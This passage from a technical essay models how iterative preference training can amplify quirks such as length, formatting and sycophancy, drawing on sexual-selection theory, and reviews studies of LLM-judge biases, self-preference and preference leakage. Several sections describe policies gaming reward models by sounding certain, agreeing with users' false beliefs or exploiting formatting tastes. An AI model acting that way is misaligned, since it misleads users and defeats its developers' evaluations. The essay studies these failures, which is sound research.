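| Reference model | Judge | Loop gain | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
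|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Frozen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed | Inherited | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Replaced | Frozen | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Replaced | Inherited | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 3.3 | 34 |

In general, the loop gain is $\rho + \eta\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\rho$ is 1 for a replaced anchor and 0 for a fixed one. If each round's reference model had an average halfway between the original's and the last policy's, $\rho$ would be 0.5, the gain would be 0.75, and the quirk would settle at 0.4. Kimi K2 has a moving reference point and a fixed set of hand-picked examples, so it presumably also falls between a fixed and a replaced anchor.

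The anchor makes more difference than the judge in the first ten rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the anchor's importance. It found that traits grew reliably when each cycle of DPO continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original model. With a replaced anchor, any positive $\eta$ technically produces a runaway, but it may be too slow to matter. At $\eta = 0.02$ the steps grow by 1% a round and take 70 rounds to double. The average after ten rounds would be 1.05, against 1.0 with a frozen judge, which is too small a difference to detect by watching the policy alone.

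### Lande's condition again

The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, much as natural selection pulls the male trait back toward its survival optimum. The strength of the pull is $\beta/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. Substituting $\beta/\sigma^2$ for $c/b$ and $\eta$ for $B/G$ turns Lande's condition into $\eta > \beta/\sigma^2$, the same threshold as for an inherited judge with a fixed anchor. Replacing the anchor is like moving the survival optimum to the males' current trait value every generation.

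Setting $\beta = 2$ makes the fixed anchor look safer than it may be. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier bullet-point example, the same judge would move the average by two standard deviations in one round if training reached the optimum. At that value of $\beta$, a fixed anchor would hold back an inherited judge only if $\eta$ were below 0.1.

Real task success is a separate pull. Suppose answers are best at the original length, and one more unit of length costs $cz$ in reward when the average is $z$. If the developer replaces the anchor and the judge inherits, the loop gain becomes

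$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}(\eta - c)$$

and a runaway needs $\eta > c$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, the average eventually settles at 2.0. With $c = 0.4$ it never settles, and the steps grow by 5% a round.

But this cost affects training only if it lowers the reward. Failing a unit test, for example, lowers a program's score directly. If the judge is the only source of reward and favors long-winded answers, $c$ is zero during training, however much those answers annoy users once the model is deployed.

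### When the same weights write and judge

The analogy is weakest at the link between trait and preference. A training loop has no mating to create that link and no recombination to weaken it. When DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers, the same weights write the answers and grade them, which is more like a single gene with two effects.

Biologists have modeled that situation as well. Some animals choose mates that resemble themselves, so the genes for a trait also set the preference for it. Servedio and Bürger (2018), in *The Effects on Parapatric Divergence of Linkage between Preference and Trait Loci*, compared this with a trait and a preference that depend on separate genes. In their model, two populations that have already diverged start to exchange migrants. If one gene controls both the trait and the preference, whichever trait is common in a population has an advantage there, because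 more females carry it and therefore prefer it. Moderate choosiness then keeps the populations more different than natural selection alone would. If the genes are separate, mate choice tends to make the populations more alike.

Two genes very close together on a chromosome behave like a single gene for about $1/r$ generations, where $r$ is the rate at which recombination separates them. A model's weights don't recombine when a developer copies them, so $\eta$ could well be larger and last longer than the weak correlations that Roff and Fairbairn consider plausible in animals.

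That seems to make a runaway more likely, but preferring one's own type is different from preferring more of a trait. Servedio and Bürger note that when a trait clusters around a single value, a preference for one's own type can keep it there. A model that judges its own answers might similarly favor its typical length and give longer answers lower scores.

The formal analysis of self-rewarding models in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has this property. It defines the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it, and it makes each policy the next reference model. In the notation used here, every round raises the policy's probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them. For a bell curve of lengths with $\beta = 2$, each round cuts the variance by a third but leaves the average length unchanged, even though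 the anchor and the judge both change.

The result is different for a quirk that an answer either has or lacks. A policy might have only two possible answers to a request, one with bullets and one without. Five rounds of training with Fu and colleagues' reward would raise the share of answers with bullets from 60% to 96%, or lower it from 40% to 4%. The more common habit becomes dominant, as the common trait does in self-referent mating, although no one favored bullets as such. Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start and make a model confident and consistent. They measure success by the probability a model gives to its own most likely answer, which need not be a good one.

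Using DPO's score as the reward instead brings back the open-ended taste. If the reference model's bell curve is centered on 0 and the policy's on $z$, the score rises linearly with length, with slope $\beta z/\sigma^2$. A developer who used it as the next judge would therefore have $\eta = \beta/\sigma^2$ exactly. With a fixed anchor, each round would reproduce the previous policy. If the developer replaced the anchor each round but still computed the score against the original model, the quirk would double every round.

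So the same weights can sharpen a habit or exaggerate it, depending on how the developer gets judgments from them. Most current judges choose the better response or grade against a rubric, and their taste could have either effect. A judge's preference for text like its own also doesn't prove that it inherited anything from the policy. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis by the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, found that models from different developers largely favored the same model-written prose, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

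Sharing weights also means that training a model to judge can change how it writes, an effect these equations leave out. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model in two ways. One version learned only from whether its programs passed their tests. The other also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failed ones, using the same small set of trainable weights. After five iterations, the second version's divergence from the original model was about 34 times the first's. On a separate benchmark, the second version solved 77.1% of problems at the first attempt, down from 79.6% before training. The first version still solved 79.6%.

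This is weak evidence about judging. Repair examples had 20 times the weight of comparisons in the extra training, the reward always came from running the code, and Batjargal and Tomuro ran each condition once. The experiment does show that shared weights can change a lot for reasons unrelated to a judge's taste.

### Limits on the growth

All four loops above hold the variance constant, which is exact for a bell curve with a straight-line reward and unlikely otherwise. If answers either have a quirk or lack it, the variance shrinks as the share that have it approaches 100%. Preference training may also make answers more alike in general. Suppose each round cuts the variance in length by 10%. With a replaced anchor and a frozen judge, the average length then reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and can never pass 1.0. If the judge inherits as well, the average reaches 1.4 after ten rounds, compared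 with 3.3 under constant variance, and levels off at about 3.8 instead of growing without limit.

A policy can get new variation from random sampling, new prompts and human-written examples instead of mutation and recombination. Roe and colleagues found that variety rose at first in DPO runs where a trait was growing, so it doesn't always shrink.

Developers can also intervene, which nobody does for wild peafowl. They can replace the judge, go back to an old reference model or filter a phrase out of the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped in one of the company's models after it retired a "Nerdy" personality. But someone has to notice the quirk first, and a favorite word is easier to notice than a slow drift toward longer or more soothing answers.

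The number of generations matters too. Uyeda and colleagues followed their simulated animals for thousands of generations, and no product line has had nearly that many. A loop gain of 1.05 would take decades of yearly releases to do much harm. But the judge and the reference model can change many times within a single training run, so the same gain could matter much sooner there.

### Earlier comparisons with machine learning

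Ryan Kidd compared Fisher's process with machine learning in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a model manipulates its own training to protect its goal. Kidd argued that Fisherian runaway is not gradient hacking, because no agent chooses the ornament. Kidd instead treated the peacock's tail as an example of a search that moves in small steps and follows an easy indicator of quality past the point where it is useful. Kidd suggested adapting ecologists' models of runaway selection and testing them in very small machine-learning models.

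One difference Kidd also noted is that ordinary neural-network training adjusts a single model and has no population. This matters less for the policy, because its possible answers form a kind of population, and training changes how common each one is. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts from an identity that biologists use to account for changes in an average. The part of the change due to selection equals the variance of a trait times the slope of fitness on that trait. If we define an answer's fitness as the factor by which training multiplies its probability, the slope is $w/\beta$, and the selection part is again $w\sigma^2/\beta$.

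Frank shows that updates to a single set of parameters have the same form, with a measure of distance in place of the variance. But Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can't establish that training and mating behave alike. There is also still no population of judges, only one judge with one weight, so $\eta$ must come from how developers build the next judge.

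A commenter on Kidd's post doubted that Fisher's process could have positive feedback. If other choosers most favor a trait value of 0.5 and the healthiest value is 0, then a chooser who wants successful offspring should aim somewhere in between, which pulls the trait back toward 0. Someone replied that selection might continue for a few generations past the useful point before the harm to health stopped it.

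The objection holds for choosers who have a favorite amount and calculate the best response to everyone else. Lande's females don't calculate, and with relative preferences they have no favorite amount. The same distinction applies to judges. A judge whose ideal answer is 300 words long stops favoring longer answers once the policy reaches that length. Even with a replaced anchor and no loss in task success, the quirk can run away only if the judge's ideal length rises by more than one word for each word added to the policy's average. If the judge always favors the longer answer, a positive $\eta$ is enough.

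Later formal work on generations of models has mostly borrowed other parts of biology. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) includes a table that matches concepts in population genetics to machine learning, with entries for drift, immigration, recombination and reproductive isolation but none for mating preferences. Models have partners in this framework, since developers can merge two models by averaging their weights. In Gilestro's experiments, however, fixed rules and scores on validation tasks determine whether and how models merge, and the offspring don't inherit those criteria.

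One of Gilestro's simulations comes closer to an inherited judge. It follows 60 artificial agents for 80 generations and, in one version, scores them only on how well they agree with one another. They converge on a confident but wrong answer. Gilestro points out that this version fails by construction, since rewarding agreement will produce agreement.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) reaches a related result for simple models that predict each word from the few before it and learn from text that earlier models published. If publication merely reflects what the models already tend to write, the text loses its longer-range structure, but a standard that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can preserve that structure indefinitely. This resembles the contrast between a judge that changes with the policy and one that stays fixed, but Riis has no equivalent of a preference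 that grows along with a trait.

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent and a library of written skills that adapt to each other. Training keeps a change to the library only if it helps the current agent, and the pair becomes specialized. Tampering with the skills after training lowered success by 5 to 13 percentage points in the worst cases, and none of the tested changes to their wording or content helped beyond measurement noise. Mutual adaptation here produced a close fit instead of exaggeration, presumably because both the agent and the library were scored throughout on success at outside tasks.

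Fitting the runaway model to a real loop would require measuring the quirk's variance, the judge's weight on the quirk, and $\eta$. An experimenter can get the variance by counting, and the weight by showing the judge pairs of answers that differ only in the quirk. Measuring $\eta$ takes more work, because the experimenter has to build judges from policies that differ only in how much of the quirk they have, then compare the judges' weights.

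## Biases of AI judges and what training against a fixed judge does

Researchers have measured judges' preferences far more often than they have measured $\eta$. They usually report how often a judge favors responses with a given feature, or how often the feature changes the verdict, not how much extra reward each unit of the feature earns. These results still show which quirks a judge could pass on to a policy, and in which direction.

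### How to isolate a quirk

A correlation between a feature of answers and a judge's scores doesn't by itself show that the judge favors that feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the top scorer on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Across the benchmark's answers, that model gave higher scores to longer answers (a rank correlation of 0.27). But longer answers may be more complete, in which case a judge that ignored length would produce the same correlation.

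Fein and colleagues therefore also ran a test that held the content fixed. For a set of school math problems, they collected correct solutions averaging 171 words, incorrect ones averaging 184 words, and padded versions of the correct ones averaging 477 words. A judge that ignores length should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often. The leader was apparently one of these, which means it penalized padding even though its scores correlated positively with length.

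In a simpler kind of matched pair, the experimenter removes a feature from an answer and asks the judge to compare the two versions. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) did this with 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. Zhang and colleagues also found cases where GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once A had bold headings. In one case, both answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow.

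To test for order effects, experimenters show the judge the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. But judges sometimes give a different verdict even when the prompt is identical. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) corrected for this by sending each original prompt twice. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% after a repeat, so the order accounted for changes in only about 6% of verdicts.

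Comparing a judge's choices with human labels shows whether people share its preferences. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, where users of a public website had compared chatbots, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In another, with GPT-4 as the judge, winners averaged 325 words and losers 239. People also favored bold text and lists, but less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not share its preference for emojis and links. The two datasets contained different answers, which may explain some of the difference. People can have quirks too, so their agreement with a judge doesn't prove that a feature improves an answer.

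### What judges favored in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 altered prompts to each of seven language-model judges, two of them older models and five current in 2026. All seven had instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each alteration changed, beyond those that simply repeating the prompt would have changed.

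| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Add a fake citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Add a fake citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |

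The effect of order had nearly disappeared in the newer judges. Order matters less for runaways anyway, because the policy doesn't control which answer the judge sees first. If the developer randomizes the order, this bias mostly adds noise to the labels. Fein and colleagues found a related bias that a policy could exploit. When an answer listed several options, reward models' preferences shifted by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared.

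GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges penalized them, as did the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' math test. The developers of those reward models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed this, because a judge that penalizes padding would still pick the better answer. In the training-loop equations, these judges have a negative $w$ for padding, so the equations predict that answers would get steadily shorter.

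Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version that sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 judge picked it 68 percentage points less often. Part of this drop may be sound judgment, since an angry explanation of a price discount may also be less clear. Judges' reactions to the citations may also be partly sound, because the citations were all invented and sometimes implausible. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* suggests that the problem is general.

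The 2026 study covered 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of correct answers, and the models' accuracy at identifying them fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

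Reward models can also favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which each reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models switched to favoring the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 did so 31% of the time.

Some reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and compared these figures with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with at least some of the ten. A policy could therefore gain reward by sounding more like a favored model. This bias differs from self-preference because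 the judge need not have written the answers it favors.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 of every 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary judges in the table. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 of every 100 verdicts for one and 27 for the other, but only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Turning a model into this kind of judge can evidently add a bias that the original model barely had.

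For tone, citations, order and claimed majorities, the typical decision model's probability also moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. If a developer used that probability as a reward, training would respond to those shifts too.

### From a fixed reward to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much a fixed reward changes any behavior. Let $g(y)$ measure the behavior in an answer. For example, it could be 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, the optimal policy changes the average of $g$ by

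$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. If the penalty $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, this is approximately $\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)/\beta$. When $g$ is the amount of a quirk and the reward is $w$ times that amount, the result is $w\sigma^2/\beta$, the same step as in the bell-curve model.

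According to the formula, a behavior can become more common if answers with it tend to get higher rewards, even if the judge doesn't reward the behavior itself. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change, because the exponential gives them so much weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers by reward makes a model agree more or less with users who express a false belief in a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher,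 and less common on the rest. A single judge can thus make a habit more common on some requests and less common on others, and an overall average could hide both effects.

### The format experiments

Zhang and colleagues followed two quirks, bold text and lists, from the training data to the reward model and then to the policy. They removed all answers with the relevant format from a set of comparisons, then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward model scored the formatted version higher.

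| Added pairs, relative to the original data | Bold text wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The original set had about 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs. These pairs were probably so effective because the two answers in each differed only in format, so the reward model could attribute the preference to nothing else. The win rates don't measure how large the bonus for formatting was, so we can't use them to predict how far a policy would move.

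In the first policy experiment, a Llama model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the Llama model on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. The Llama model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model trained without any added pairs.

For the next experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose a starting model with milder formatting habits and a reward model that favored both formats. They trained one policy with offline DPO, using answers the starting model had written to all 60,000 prompts before training began. They trained another with online iterative DPO in three batches of 20,000 prompts, with the latest policy writing the answers for each batch. After its first batch, the online policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after all 60,000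 prompts, and its use kept rising. A third policy, trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also ended up using more formatting than the offline one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the policy generates new answers during training. Offline DPO learns only from pairs of answers the starting model wrote, and it has little left to correct once the policy ranks those pairs as the judge did. An online policy keeps producing new answers, so it can keep finding ones that exploit the judge's preferences.

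That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed other things too. The online DPO runs replaced the reference model after each batch, which lets a quirk keep growing under a frozen judge. PPO started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so it was less constrained to stay close to its reference model. The results show that a fixed judge can produce strong exaggeration, but not how much of it came from fresh answers.

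Online training doesn't always exaggerate more, either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions, with answers from two demographic groups mixed in different proportions. On questions that the training data covered, the models favored the majority group by more than its share of the data. This effect was weakest when training ended with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that compares the rewards of several new answers to the same question, and stronger when it ended with DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that once most new answers choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ and GRPO has little to learn from. This corresponds to running out of variance in the runaway model. It happens quickly with multiple-choice answers, but a chatbot's open-ended answers have more room to vary,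 since it can nearly always add another list.

### Quirks that accompany quality

A quirk can also spread when the judge doesn't favor it. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. It ends 60% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones with a short summary. The summaries don't affect the judge's choices, and it picks the better answer 90% of the time.

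| Which answer has a summary | Pairs | Wins for the answer with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better one | 480 | 432 |
| Only the worse one | 80 | 8 |
| Both | 120 | – |
| Neither | 320 | – |

In 560 of the pairs, exactly one answer has a summary, and that answer wins 440 times, or 79%. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that a comparison shows which answer is better but not why. A reward model that could recognize quality perfectly would give summaries no bonus, because quality would account for these wins, while one that could recognize only summaries would give them a Bradley–Terry bonus of 1.3. Real reward models presumably fall in between, because a summary is much easier to detect than a sound argument.

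Even the perfect reward model would make summaries more common. If half the policy's answers are good at first, 40% of its answers have a summary. If training raises the share of good answers to 90% and changes nothing else, 56% will have one. That figure can't go past 60%, the rate among good answers. Training with the reward model that scores only whether an answer has a summary has no such limit, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy would add a summary to 90% of its answers.

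In Roff's crickets, selection for calling time similarly changed other parts of the song as a side effect. In the training loop, the side effect can also create a new preference. A test with matched pairs would find a preference for summaries in the reward model trained on the original judge's choices, but not in the judge itself.

### Optimizing too hard

A reward model can give high scores to answers that the people or AI that labeled its training data would reject. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes what usually happens when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model. The policy's scores keep rising, but the quality of its answers by human standards improves only for a while and then often declines, which researchers call over-optimization.

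Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied overoptimisation over four rounds of training. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judges. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of answers from the latest policy. A new reward model, about a hundredth of its size, learned from those labels and then supplied the reward for training.

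The first round corresponds to training against a fixed reward model. The policy's gold score collapsed and became negative once its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy. For comparison, the ten rounds of growing length in the earlier example produced a divergence of 0.5 nats.

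Later rounds went better because each new reward model learned from the kinds of answers the policy had started to write. The most reliable approach was to keep all earlier comparisons and restart the policy from the original model each time. Policies trained this way kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, although improvement slowed after three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four.

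Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. In one set of runs, they over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues think the long training left too little variety in the answers. These were very small models, but the result suggests that replacing a flawed reward model may not undo the habits a policy has already learned from it.

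### Exaggeration without a growing preference

A frozen judge can also produce what looks like runaway growth. Suppose a closing line starts in 1% of answers and its odds of appearing multiply by 2.7 every round, as the odds of bullet points did when the developer kept replacing the reference model.

| Round | Share of answers with the line | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
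| 1 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 18.7 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 24.4 |
| 6 | 80.3% | 20.3 |

The share more than doubles in each of the first few rounds, even though the judge never changes. The odds are therefore a better measure than the percentage for detecting runaway growth in a yes-or-no habit.

The odds are not a perfect test either, because a frozen judge's bias may be stronger for some answers than for others. It might barely favor a 150-word answer over a 100-word one but strongly prefer 450 words to 400. The push toward length would then strengthen as the policy's answers grew, even though the judge had not changed.

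A more direct test is to give the judge the same set of matched pairs in every round. A frozen judge will give the same results each time, apart from random variation. If a later judge favors the quirk more strongly on those pairs, the preference itself has grown.

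## How judges inherit preferences from the models before them

A preference can grow from one generation to the next only if the new judge is an earlier model or is built from an earlier model's answers, verdicts or weights. Researchers have studied all of these routes, usually because they worry that biased judges make benchmarks unfair. Their experiments are also the best available evidence on whether a judge's preferences follow the habits of the model it came from.

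### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right about them, so a measure of self-preference needs an outside standard. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They defined the bias as

$$P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people prefer its own}) - P(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{people prefer the other})$$

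GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives it a score of 0.52, the highest of eight models. An even-handed judge would agree with people equally often in both cases and score 0. Three of the models scored below 0.

That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. When one model is usually better, a judge that assesses quality imperfectly will tend to miss the exceptions, even if it isn't biased toward that model.

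Nobody had told the judges which answers were their own, so Wataoka and colleagues examined whether perplexity could explain the judges' bias toward them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model's own answers naturally have low perplexity for it. Four of the six judges they could test favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and each did so about equally whether or not it had written that answer. Several Llama models showed the same tendency. The researchers could not test GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities.

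If this explanation is right, self-preference is unlikely to cause runaway growth in a trait such as length. Like Fu and colleagues' reward, it would favor the policy's usual length rather than push the average higher. Familiarity could entrench a layout that most answers already use, but something else would have to make that layout common first.

Models may also prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with math, factual and programming questions, which have verifiable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a math problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still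 chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they generally chose their own answer more often.

Even this may have little to do with authorship. A model that has failed a problem may not recognize the right solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The table shows the judge's average probability of choosing its own inferior answer, and how much of that probability disappeared after the replacement.

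| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Math | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | Summarizing news (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

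Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. The remaining self-preference tended to be larger in bigger models, although the math result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on just 20 problems. The control also weakened another of Chen and colleagues' findings, that judges favor their own wrong answers less if they reason before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the bias in some judges and increased it in others, including several Qwen models.

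The newest models still have some version of the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks drawn from Epoch's research. This could be self-preference or the general liking for model-written prose that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes.

### Preference leakage

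Judges can also favor models that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones against each other.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge. The leakage score for a pair of models is

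$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right], \qquad \bar{W}_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar{W}_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student averages 50% across the two judges and the score is 20%. A student that is simply better wins more often under both judges, and that alone doesn't raise the score.

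Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting pair.

| Relation of the answer-writing model to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company and series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
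| Same company, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Not every pair of judges produced leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another. The score measures only differences between the two judges' preferences, so it would also be near zero if both judges overrated both students equally.

The features that leaked seem to be quirks, such as style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as math.

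How the student learned also mattered. Copying a model's answers gave the score of 23.6%, while DPO on that model's choices between answers gave 5.2%. Labels evidently transmitted less than text here, but Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge's choices between lists of numbers could pass on its preference for a particular animal.

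The second and third rows of the table come closest to a chain of generations. A model trained on the judge's answers then produced answers to train a new student. The judge favored this "grandchild" almost as much as a direct student, so the style survived two rounds of copying. But the judge was the first model in the chain and never changed. For the preference to grow across generations, a judge that comes after the model would need to have a stronger preference because of it.

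### Judges trained on another model's verdicts

Small judges are often trained to imitate an earlier, larger model. To avoid paying for the large model's verdicts indefinitely, developers collect a set of them, usually with written explanations, and fine-tune a small open model on them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the small judge then picks the large model's answers much more often than they deserve, a tendency they call teacher preference bias.

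The main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately bad answer, such as one that wandered off topic, and another model had written a better one. Mistral 7B chose the better answer 32.2% of the time before training as a judge. That fell to 26.9% after training on verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 18.2% after training on verdicts from GPT-4. Yet the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts agreed slightly more often with human votes on ordinary answers (58.3%, against 56.5%), so it was not just a worse judge. Training on verdicts from a small Qwen model raised Mistral's rate of choosing the better answer to 36.0%, which suggests that the choice of teacher matters more than the training itself.

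Liu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations. They kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same winner, so that the two sets of training data differed only in the explanations. The gap between the resulting judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one dataset but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on another. They conclude that both verdicts and explanations carry the bias, but the evidence is better for the explanations.

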